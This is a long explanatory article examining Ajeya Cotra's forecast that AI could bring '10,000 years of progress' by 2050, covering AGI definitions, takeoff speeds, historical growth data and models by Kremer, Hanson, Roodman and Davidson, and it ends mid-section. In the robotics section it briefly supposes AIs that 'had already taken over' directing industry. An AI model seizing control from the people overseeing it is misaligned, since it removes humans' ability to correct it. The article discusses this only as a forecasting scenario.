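# Ajeya Cotra's claim that AI could bring 10,000 years of progress by 2050

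## What did Ajeya Cotra say, and what did she mean by AGI?

Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop and studies the risk of people losing control of it. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published on 17 February 2026, she said there is "a pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 "will look as different from today as today does from the hunter-gatherer era". She expects AI to cause this change by taking over people's intellectual work and then their physical work, including the work of making more AI.

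Most economists expect far less than this. Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, and electricity, television, computers and the internet did not visibly raise that rate. Many economists think AI won't either. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, said that serious people at one extreme expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while those at the other expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. The two groups still disagree after hearing each other's arguments.

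The interview is episode 235 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which is run by a career-advice nonprofit. Wiblin and Cotra recorded it on 20 October 2025, four months before it came out. She was then a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. She had worked on AI research and strategy since 2018 and led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety in 2024. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Ajeya Cotra*, she also ran a $25 million program to fund tests of what AI agents can do. By the time the episode came out, she had joined METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* lists her current work as threat modeling and risk assessment for loss of control, and her degree as electrical engineering and computer sciences, from Berkeley. The claim about 2050 is her own, not a METR finding.

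### The statement and its summaries

Wiblin had asked why so many disputes about AI come down to how much it will speed up science and industry. Cotra answered that a lot of people have stopped caring whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives soon. For her claim, AGI has to mean AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can do. She said plenty of people now expect something called AGI by 2030, but also expect the years to 2050 to bring about as much change as the years from 2000 to 2025. Her own view, according to 80,000 Hours' transcript, is that there will be "10,000 years of progress rather than 25 years of progress" because of "AI automating all intellectual activity".

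Cotra offered only loose odds, and other people's versions of her claim differ in small ways that matter. In his written introduction to the episode, Wiblin called it "a meaningful chance" of that much change in 23 years and attributed the change to the arrival of AGI, a term Cotra had just complained about. Nathan Labenz, who re-ran the interview on his own podcast, made the claim conditional in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. In his version, she finds it "quite plausible" that automation will meet no insurmountable bottleneck, and if so, 2050 could look that strange. The Lifeboat Foundation headlined its repost with the claim that by 2050 "we could get '10,000 years of technological progress'", which leaves out the odds and makes a comparison between two ways of life sound like a measurement of technology.

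Cotra gave no percentage for her "pretty good chance", but her other forecasts help somewhat. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI: a population of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself if every human died. She thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. If she gives better than even odds to that by early 2036, fourteen years before 2050, then her "pretty good chance" is probably closer to 50% than to a remote possibility. This is an inference, though, since a self-sustaining machine economy could exist and still not change the world on the scale she describes.

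### From automated thinking to robots that build robots

Cotra's claim is broader than the familiar one about AI improving itself. The familiar story starts with AI research automation, in which AI designs, tests and trains better AI. It continues with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each improvement comes faster than the last. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a software-only version of this loop could run especially fast because it involves no waiting for factories. The story ends with superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain.

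Cotra takes that loop seriously, but she told Wiblin it is only one of the loops that have to close. Better software still runs on chips, which come from factories full of machines that other machines built, and so on down to raw materials. Automating that whole chain is a much larger task than automating a research lab, and she thinks people discuss it too little because it comes later.

Her sequence begins, probably in the early 2030s, with top-human-expert-dominating AI, a term she takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Such an AI does any task possible from a computer better than the best human expert in that field. It would do virology better than the best virologist working remotely, and software engineering better than the best software engineer. This is a higher bar than AGI, which has to be able to do the work but doesn't have to outperform the best experts. She expects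 weaker and narrower systems to have changed the world a good deal by then.

Next, these AIs would get robotic equipment, at first by directing human workers to build it. Cotra thinks this would happen whether people were still in charge or the AIs had already taken over, since either would want to automate physical work. She has "pretty wide uncertainty" about how hard it will be, but guesses that within a year, or maybe a couple of years, the AIs would control enough machinery to run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials. She is encouraged that the approach behind recent AI (large models, lots of data, imitation) seems to be working in robotics too.

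Then AIs and robots make more AIs and robots. According to Cotra, the 2% growth rate is no longer a useful guide at that point, because such an economy is limited by physics, which may not be what limits an economy run by people.

Cotra's dates together imply that the loop would close around 2032 to 2035, which fits the forecast of self-sufficient AI she published three months after the recording. That would leave about fifteen years for the growth itself. The middle step looks the most open to challenge. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, debated it with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years, because physical technologies keep taking longer than their prototypes suggest. Cotra replied that today's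 humanoid robots lack good brains more than good bodies, and AI companies are improving the brains. She also suggested a route that might not depend on robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research toward tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, bypassing much of existing industry.

Cotra gave the early-2030s date a year ago and has since moved toward earlier dates. By March 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she was calling her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. On 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discussed a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic and wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Because she called the extrapolation naive, it should not be read as her considered forecast,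 but it puts the first step of the sequence years before the date she gave Wiblin.

"Automated" also needs a definition, because AI can do most of a job long before it can do without people. Cotra's test for full automation of AI research, restated in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), is to imagine that the leading AI company fires its entire technical staff. If its rate of progress on the relevant benchmarks falls by less than 25%, AI research is fully automated. She admits the 25% is arbitrary. In every major industry so far, removing all the workers would stop production entirely, a loss of 100%. Without farm workers, for example, nobody would run the combine harvesters. She calls the point when the loss first drops below 100% "adequacy", because machines can then barely keep production going without people. Forecasts of adequacy and of her 25% threshold could easily be years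 apart, even though both are about "automated AI research".

### The DealBook panel

The term AGI has the same problem, to a greater degree. Cotra's example is a panel she sat on in December 2024 at the DealBook Summit, a business conference that The New York Times holds in New York. *The A.I. Revolution* (The New York Times, 2024) lists ten panelists, including Cotra, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, two venture investors, executives from Google and Microsoft, and the law professor Tim Wu.

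Near the start, the moderator, Times columnist Kevin Roose, asked whether AGI was more likely than not by 2030. As Cotra remembers it, he defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight people raised their hands. Cotra did not, because she expected AGI somewhat later. A couple of questions later, Roose asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years. Eight of the ten, not including Cotra, said it would create more.

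Cotra was in neither group, so even on the lower count of seven hands, at least six of the other nine panelists held both views. They expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do everything a person can do, and that by the end of 2034 AI would have added more jobs than it removed.

These two beliefs are compatible. Employers, regulators and customers might take decades to hand over work that AI could already do, or people might keep paying for human company and craft however good the machines get. But when Cotra pressed some of the panelists later in the session, they backed away from the definition instead of making either argument. They asked what AGI really means, and said that we more or less have it already and that people keep moving the goalposts. She concluded that investors in particular tend to use the word for something like GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in 2025. Her evidence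 is her memory of a conversation on a stage, so the exact counts shouldn't be relied on, but it is easy to find other people backing away from the definition in the same way.

Definitions of AGI vary widely. For another session of the same summit, The New York Times (2024) described AGI as a machine that can do "anything the human brain can do". OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't require AI to outperform humans at all work. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Benjamin Larsen, who leads the Forum's council on AGI, gave a working definition that requires only human-like cognitive function across a range of digital settings, and said that some systems already achieve this to some extent. Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, was basically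 AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because the model could not yet do various useful things people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit, though she did not think the point was worth arguing about much.

Cotra is bothered by people who reason that if AGI came out last year and the world looks the same, AGI must not be a big deal. They then stop caring whether the next model deserves the name. But last year's experience taught them nothing about AI that can do all intellectual work, because no such AI existed. Using the term loosely also makes forecasts harder to interpret. Cotra suspects that the people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately forecasting a milder version of it.

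She tries to avoid the word for this reason, and her substitutes tend to define AI by its effects on the world. Years before the DealBook panel, she was using "transformative AI", which she explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* as AI capable of speeding up economic growth tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year. "Self-sufficient AI" is a newer term of the same kind. It is easier to agree on whether the power plants would keep running with everybody dead than on whether a chatbot is generally intelligent.

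### Takeoff speed

If nearly everyone now expects some kind of AGI soon, the disagreement has to be about what happens next. The usual name for this is takeoff speed: how fast the world changes once AI can automate research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both ends of that interval too slippery and measures physical technology instead. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and so on. Take the average pace of those fields over the last 20 years or so, when people did the work. How many years of progress, at that old pace, would they now make in one calendar year? (Her 10,000 years in the interview are a different unit. They are the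 years history actually took, and for most of them technology barely moved.)

People who believe in a fast takeoff expect automated AI research to produce vastly superhuman AI within months, while the physical world hardly changes. They expect that AI to then create technologies in months, weeks or even days that would have taken humans centuries. In a slow takeoff, the feedback loop starts only once robots have automated the chip factories and the rest of the supply chain, so the change is more gradual and visible earlier. Even then, the world becomes unrecognizable within years.

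Cotra's own sequence combines parts of the fast and slow versions. She told Wiblin that once AI research is automated, AI progress that would otherwise have taken ten years or more might take a year or two, or even six months. Robots and factories then transform the world by 2050, as in the slow version. She suspects that most people who are relaxed about AI risk expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science will only speed up research modestly or keep it from slowing down. Most of the DealBook panel seems to belong in this group, since they expected AGI by 2030 but a job market in 2034 that anyone from 2024 would recognize.

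## How much change is 10,000 years of progress in 25 years?

Cotra's statement about 2050 makes two comparisons that imply very different amounts of change. In the first, 2050 will differ from today as much as today differs from the time when everyone hunted and gathered. The second contrasts 10,000 years of progress with the 25 that most people expect. Those 25 are years at the modern pace, so a listener could easily assume the 10,000 are too. But a typical year in the last 10,000 brought far less change than 2025 did, so 10,000 years at the modern pace would bring much more change than all of history since farming began.

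### The change since 10,000 BC

*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, by the economist J. Bradford De Long (1998), covers that whole history. The table uses his figures in 1990 dollars. The last two columns update them and show the yearly growth that would produce the same rise again in 25 years.

| | 10,000 BC | 2000 | Rise by 2024 | Growth needed for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4 million | 6.3 billion | 2,000-fold | 36% a year |
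| Income per person | $344 | $6,103 | 30-fold | 15% a year |
| World output | $1.4 billion | $38,282 billion | 60,000-fold | 55% a year |

The update assumes that the population is 8 billion and that income per person has recently grown by about 2.2% a year. That rate comes from RNA News' *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady*, which shows average income rising from about $11,000 in 1994 to $21,000 in 2024, in 2021 prices.

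The ancient figures are very weak. De Long took his population numbers from an earlier paper, and his income numbers from a series that starts in 1820. Between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when incomes were higher. He assumed the same was true earlier, and estimated incomes from how fast the population seemed to be growing. The population estimates are mostly educated guesses, according to Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (2023). One widely copied set of estimates for the time before 10,000 BC relies partly on how densely gorillas live today, and its compilers joked that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky. The published estimates mostly agree, but largely because later authors borrowed from earlier ones.

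The growth rates are not very sensitive to these errors. If De Long's figure for output in 10,000 BC is ten times too low or too high, the growth needed is 42% or 70% a year instead of 55%. His treatment of new goods matters about as much. The table uses the series that Newberry considers the most accurate, which does not adjust for new goods. De Long preferred to multiply modern output by four, because about three-quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, though he called this choice somewhat arbitrary. This adjustment raises the growth needed to about 21% a year for income per person and 64% for output.

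When growth takes off matters more. If it takes off only around 2035, when Cotra's dates suggest that AIs and robots could be making more AIs and robots, all the progress would have to fit into 15 years. Income per person would have to grow by about 25% a year, and output would have to more than double every year.

Income and output give such different answers because there are 2,000 times as many people now as in 10,000 BC. The human population won't grow 2,000-fold again by 2050. AIs and robots could do the extra work instead, but the output would then be shared among only about 8 billion people. A 30-fold rise in average income would bring it to about $630,000 a year in 2021 prices, while a 60,000-fold rise in output would bring it to more than $1 billion.

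Energy is another reason to prefer the smaller number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that people use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, a 60,000-fold rise would take six times all of that sunlight. It would also make the planet uninhabitable, since the paper calculates that fusion plants producing even half as much power as the sunlight would warm Earth by tens of degrees. An economy of that size would have to use far less energy per dollar or do much of its work in space. A 30-fold rise would need about 0.3% of the sunlight, which would be a huge building project but not obviously impossible.

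Cotra was talking about how different the world would look, which neither number quite measures. In De Long's series, the average person in 1300 was slightly poorer than the average hunter-gatherer in 10,000 BC, at $331 a year against $344. Yet people in 1300 had cities, writing, universities and gunpowder, and a visitor from 10,000 BC would have found their world very strange. So the world could change as much as Cotra describes with less growth than the table shows. It might also grow that much and look more familiar than she expects, if people spent the money on larger versions of what they already have.

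### Ten thousand years at today's pace

Fitting 10,000 modern years of progress into 25 years means making 400 years of progress every year, or a century of progress every three months. If the speedup starts only in 2032, the pace has to be about 555 years of progress per year.

Fitting 10,000 years of economic growth into 25 years is impossible in any ordinary sense. At 2% a year, 10,000 years of growth would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶. That is about a million times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, around 10⁸⁰.

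Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, used a similar calculation to argue that 2% growth is temporary. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked for years, and the two hold similar views on growth. He calculates that after 8,200 years at 2%, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Faster growth would reach the same limit sooner. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20. Fitting 10,000 years of 2% growth into 25 years would require the economy to double about once a month.

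Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that economic value doesn't have to use up matter. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, so perhaps quality could keep rising forever. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replied using the most generous assumptions he could. He assumed that the best single second of your life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that a person could have a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy could be a person having that year. At 2% growth, the economy would still pass this total after roughly 9,000 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting that moves the date by only about a century.) For growth to continue at that rate until year 10,000, each of those atom-sized people would need a year about 300 million times better than the perfect one.

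Karnofsky argues that a trend only a couple of centuries old is a poor reason to expect this, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. His argument is persuasive for output, but it doesn't affect the comparison with history, because a 60,000-fold rise is about 16 doublings and his limit is around 230 doublings away.

### Technology instead of output

Cotra's claim is about progress, though, and technology can progress without output rising at the same rate. In her newsletter post of 12 February 2026 on takeoff speeds, she measures progress in physical technology by the number of years it would take at the recent human pace. She draws three curves for what might follow if AI takes over all the intellectual work of science in mid-2028.

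If there is no takeoff, each year continues to bring roughly one year of progress, perhaps two, and the world advances by roughly 25 to 45 years by 2050. In a slow takeoff, progress starts to speed up before 2028 and keeps speeding up for several years.

In a fast takeoff, progress stays slow for some months after AI takes over the science, then accelerates sharply. Cotra's examples of what follows are molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), the copying of whole brains into computers, computers that waste almost no energy, and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. If AI made two centuries of such progress in a month, that would be 2,400 years of progress per year, well above the 400 per year needed to fit 10,000 years of modern progress into 25.

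It is unclear whether that pace could last. Cotra estimates that these technologies are centuries away at the human rate of progress. At 400 years of progress a year, the world would have them within a year or two, and would still have more than 9,000 years' worth of discoveries to make. It is hard to say what those would be. Nothing can travel faster than light, and no solar panel can produce more energy than falls on it, so some fields would be finished. Mathematics has no obvious end, but endless new theorems would not necessarily make the world look any different. Karnofsky also presumes that technology has limits.

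Cotra seems to expect the same. She told 80,000 Hours that the futurists who worry about AI agree that it will probably bring technology close to its physical limits in the coming decades. That claim is about where technology ends up, and it doesn't require 10,000 years of progress at the modern rate. The claim and her mention of hunter-gatherers suggest that she meant the comparison with history, and that the 10,000 is the rough number of years since people began to farm.

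A rough count suggests that all past invention amounts to only a few centuries of progress at the average pace since 1500. Karnofsky noticed that 553 of the 654 pages in *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, a history of inventions that begins in 4 million BC, cover the time after 1500. If each page represents the same amount of progress, everything from stone tools to the printing press adds up to about 90 years at that pace, and the whole book to less than 600. Karnofsky admits that books like this probably favor recent discoveries, but the bias would have to be enormous for the true total to be 10,000 years.

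The older way of measuring takeoff uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A slow takeoff in this sense is still extremely fast. For example, if output doubled once between 2031 and 2035, and then every year until 2050, it would rise about 65,000-fold, which is roughly the whole increase since 10,000 BC.

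### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a better-known prediction that sounds much milder than Cotra's. They think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, starting soon after AI does as much research as people do. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. The first moon landing comes in mid-1929, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Cotra's claim implies an average of 400 years of progress per year. At that rate, the bomb test would follow the discovery by five days, and the crisis would last 47 minutes.

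Their estimate comes from a standard model of how research produces growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 reflects duplicated work, so having twice as many researchers working at the same time makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The power of 2.4 is there because people tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each time technology doubles, the same researchers make progress only about a fifth as fast. In this model, technology has kept improving by about 1.25% a year only because research effort has grown by about 4% a year.

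To fit a century of progress into a decade, research effort then has to roughly double every year, reaching at least 600 times its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, AI companies can no longer make training runs bigger, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold each year, because the companies keep adding chips and making their software more efficient. After ten years it has risen 10 million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

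That figure assumes that research needs only thinking. Drug trials and physics experiments also take time and equipment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the effort required to 10,000 times today's to allow for this. That is still well below what their scenario supplies. The main dispute about bottlenecks, discussed in a later section, is whether this allowance is large enough.

Their formula also gives another way to test the claim, if it means 10,000 years of progress at today's pace. That pace already depends on research effort growing by 4% a year, and 10,000 years of such growth would multiply research effort by about 10¹⁷⁰. In their fastest scenario, AI research effort rises about 10¹⁷-fold in a decade. The formula was never meant to be extrapolated this far, so the exact exponent means little, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

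Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the other prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, and considered what it might do in the 5 to 10 years after it arrived. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

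Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Amodei's forecast that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is about ten years of progress per year, the same pace as a century in a decade, but he predicted it for only one area of science. He was also open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. The average rates are about the same, so his doubt seems to be about how quickly such a pace could begin.

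Cotra's claim can be put on the same scale. At 2% annual growth, income per person takes about 170 years to rise 30-fold, and output takes about 550 years to rise 60,000-fold. The comparison is loose because these are years of economic growth, while the two predictions above are about technology.

| Claim | Years of progress | Calendar years | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff, to 2050 | about 25 | 25 | 1 year |
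| 30-fold income per person by 2050 | 170 | 25 | 7 years |
| Amodei, biology and medicine | 50 to 100 | 5 to 10 | about 10 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, main claim | 100 | under 10 | over 10 years |
| 60,000-fold output by 2050 | 550 | 25 | 22 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, conservative scenario | over 300 | 10 | over 30 years |
| 10,000 modern years by 2050 | 10,000 | 25 | 400 years |

Measured by income per person, Cotra's claim needs a slower pace than the supposedly milder predictions, though it has to last longer. If a century-in-a-decade pace began in 2032 and continued until 2050, the world would make 180 years of progress. If incomes kept up with technology, the average person would be more than 30 times richer, which is about as much as incomes have risen since 10,000 BC.

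## Has growth sped up like this before?

Growth has sped up before. World output grew by well under 0.1% a year in 5000 BC and by nearly 4% a year between 2000 and 2019. But growth in the richest countries has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect little from AI rely on those steady 150 years, while people who expect an upheaval rely on the acceleration over 10,000 years.

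Economists who rely on the 150 years of 2% growth can explain why radio, washing machines and computers didn't speed it up. They say new technology is what keeps growth at 2%, and growth would have fallen without it. AI would then be the next invention that keeps growth at that rate. These economists also point out that someone could have made Cotra's argument about television. People who expect faster growth are tired of hearing about bottlenecks. They think the bottlenecks skeptics name might keep growth below 1,000% a year but are no reason to expect a ceiling of 2% or even 10%. Cotra admits that she is partial to this side.

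The growth rates usually given for the two records are not directly comparable. The 2% is growth in income per person in the leading economies, while Cotra's figure for 3000 BC, perhaps 0.1% a year, only makes sense as growth in total output, which then came almost entirely from population growth. It is fairer to compare world output throughout. World output growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, according to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

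The growth rate took about 6,400 years to rise tenfold and then only about 500 years to do it again. If the next tenfold rise had been quicker by the same proportion, the world economy would have been growing by 30% a year before 1950. That didn't happen, so a good theory has to explain why growth sped up for so long and why it then stopped speeding up.

### How people and ideas feed each other

The best-known theory of this kind is in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer begins with farmers on a fixed amount of land. If they find a way to grow more food, they can raise more children, and the population grows until the average person is as poor as before. Each level of technology therefore supports a certain number of people.

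Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so a population ten times as large has ten times as many ideas. Everybody can use all of them, because an invention takes no more work to create if a million people use it than if ten do. Better technology leads to a larger population, which then improves technology faster.

A simple equation describes the loop:

growth in A per year = c × A^(1+e)

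Here A is the level of technology, c is a constant, and e measures how strongly technology speeds up its own growth. If e is zero, technology grows by the same percentage every year and doubles at regular intervals.

If e is above zero, each doubling is shorter than the last. Once A has doubled, it rises 2^(1+e) times as fast, but it has twice as far to go before it doubles again. The next doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^(1+e), or 2^(−e), times as long. For e = 0.5 that is about 0.71, so if one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 707 and the one after that 500. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into about 3,400 years, at which point the equation gives infinite technology. If e is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last and the growth rate falls.

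In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They presumably chose the exact day as a joke. That day passed last month, and the population was about 8 billion.

### A million years of population

Kremer tested his version on population estimates that run from 1 million BC, when there were 125,000 early humans, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion people. The table shows some of the growth rates he calculated and the doubling times they imply.

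| Period | Population growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1700 to 1750 | 0.33% | 210 years |
| 1900 to 1920 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0% | 34 years |

Over the whole series, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. If technology had improved regardless of population size, Kremer would have found no such relationship. He got similar results when he left out the data from before 200 BC and when he used three other sets of estimates.

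His other test depends less on those estimates. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from one another. If bigger populations invent more, the larger places should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania lacked the boomerang and bone needles, according to Kremer, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

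Five places would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. But five is a small sample, and population may not explain the order. Davidson points out that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

### Growth modes and a date for infinity

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised 2000), describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In the revised version, world output doubled every 224,000 years when people hunted and every 909 years when they farmed, and it doubles every 6.3 years with industry. Growth in each period is more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before, so another jump of that size would make the economy double every week or two.

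The estimate of weeks is very shaky. Hanson based it on three earlier jumps, one of which goes from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output. An economy that doubles every 6.3 years grows by nearly 12% a year, a rate the world economy has never reached. Hanson says this is because the shift from farming to industry is still under way. In a simpler version of his model, industry doubles output every 15 years, and the next period's doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. The preferred model also gave two possible dates for the next jump, 1976 and 1996, and both had passed before he finished the revision.

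David Roodman, then Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve instead. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) covers world output from 10,000 BC, when it was $1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. His equation is the one above with output in place of technology. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can affect all later output.

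He estimates the exponent, which corresponds to e, at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. In half of his simulations, output becomes infinite by 2047, give or take 16 years.

Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and the economy needs energy and materials. When he added natural resources to one of his models, the boom used them up and output crashed to zero. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. It could shoot up, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse.

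The curve fits the last two centuries especially poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the paths Roodman simulated from earlier data, and since 1990 it has been lower than the curve implies. The date when the curve reaches infinity also changes as data are added. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman reports that the same method gives a date of 2031 if the data stop in 2000, so the next 19 years of data moved the date 16 years later. With De Long's output figures up to 2000, the date was 2022.

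By a rough calculation, output would have needed to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047 with an exponent of 0.55. Growth had averaged 3.7% a year since 2000. If the same curve starts from 3.7% instead, growth reaches 30% a year in the early 2060s and output reaches infinity around 2068. So even if the 10,000-year trend is completely reliable, it doesn't produce Cotra's 2050 date by itself, and her claim depends on AI speeding up growth sooner.

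### Why the loop broke

Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, thinks the loop between people and ideas broke in about 1880. From then on, families in developed countries had fewer children as they got richer, so more output made people richer and better educated but no longer led to more people. He expects growth to stop accelerating in that case, which is roughly what happened.

Growth held steady because the population, and with it the number of researchers, was still growing for other reasons. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, ideas get harder to find in the most plausible models, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. In the same models, growth accelerates if extra output leads to extra people. The same theory can therefore explain both the acceleration before 1880 and the steady growth since.

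Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady 2% growth in income. This weakens the case for treating 2% as the safe forecast. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, and if the theory is right, income growth will slow with it unless something other than people does the research.

It is hard to build a model that produces steady growth. The standard model, from the 1950s, does it by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates for reasons outside the model. Roodman shows what can happen without that assumption, using an example economy in which one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology together make one unit of output.

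In the first generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling workers, machines and skills doubles output from 1 to 2, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People now have four times as much to invest, so each input gains four units, from 2 to 6. Tripling workers, machines and skills triples output to 12, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. Output grows by 300% in the first generation and 800% in the second.

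The example leaves out the difficulty of finding new ideas, which could stop the acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* raises a related objection to Davidson's forecast, arguing that output goes to infinity if one exponent is above 1, but growth eventually slows if it is even slightly below 1. The warning is fair, because much depends on a number nobody has measured well. But steady growth has the same weakness, since most models produce it only if a parameter has exactly the right value.

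Davidson also considers whether growth stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the 20th century. He found that in several models, growth would have kept accelerating despite this if higher output had still led to more people. Without that link, growth in these models would have stopped accelerating even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. So he thinks the fall in births mattered more, but he isn't certain.

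### Workers that an economy can build

AI could restore the loop because people can build more AI. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human job for less money. An economy could then turn its output into workers again. The robots would have ideas that raise output, and the added output would pay for more robots.

Davidson's report was partly a check on Cotra. In a draft report, she had estimated the chance of AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. He asked whether economics gave good reason to reject such high numbers, and concluded that it didn't. His own estimates were still much lower. He gave a more than 30% chance of good enough AI arriving in time, and a more than one-third chance of explosive growth if it did. Together, these give a little over a 10% chance of growth above 30% a year at some point before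 2100. He wrote this in June 2021, before the recent progress in AI, so his estimate for the arrival of good enough AI in particular is out of date. He also thanks Cotra for extensive guidance, so his agreement that the idea is plausible is not fully independent evidence.

The economists in the largest survey Davidson could find were far more skeptical. On average they expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and every one of them was at least 90% sure that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey showed them growth rates only from 1900 to 2000, and it didn't mention AI.

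One common objection is that growth of 30% a year is too far above anything the world has seen, since even China averaged less than 10% during its boom. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 was also unprecedented, so ruling out unprecedented growth would have been a mistake before. His reply answers the claim that 30% is impossible, but it supports Cotra's timetable less well, because the rise from 0.3% to 3% took five centuries and her timetable requires a larger rise within about a decade.

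### How much of the record is guesswork?

The most thorough critique of the 10,000-year trend is *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020) by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. He traced the old numbers to their sources and found that most were extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological data, and the best of it is a slightly poor fit for steady acceleration.

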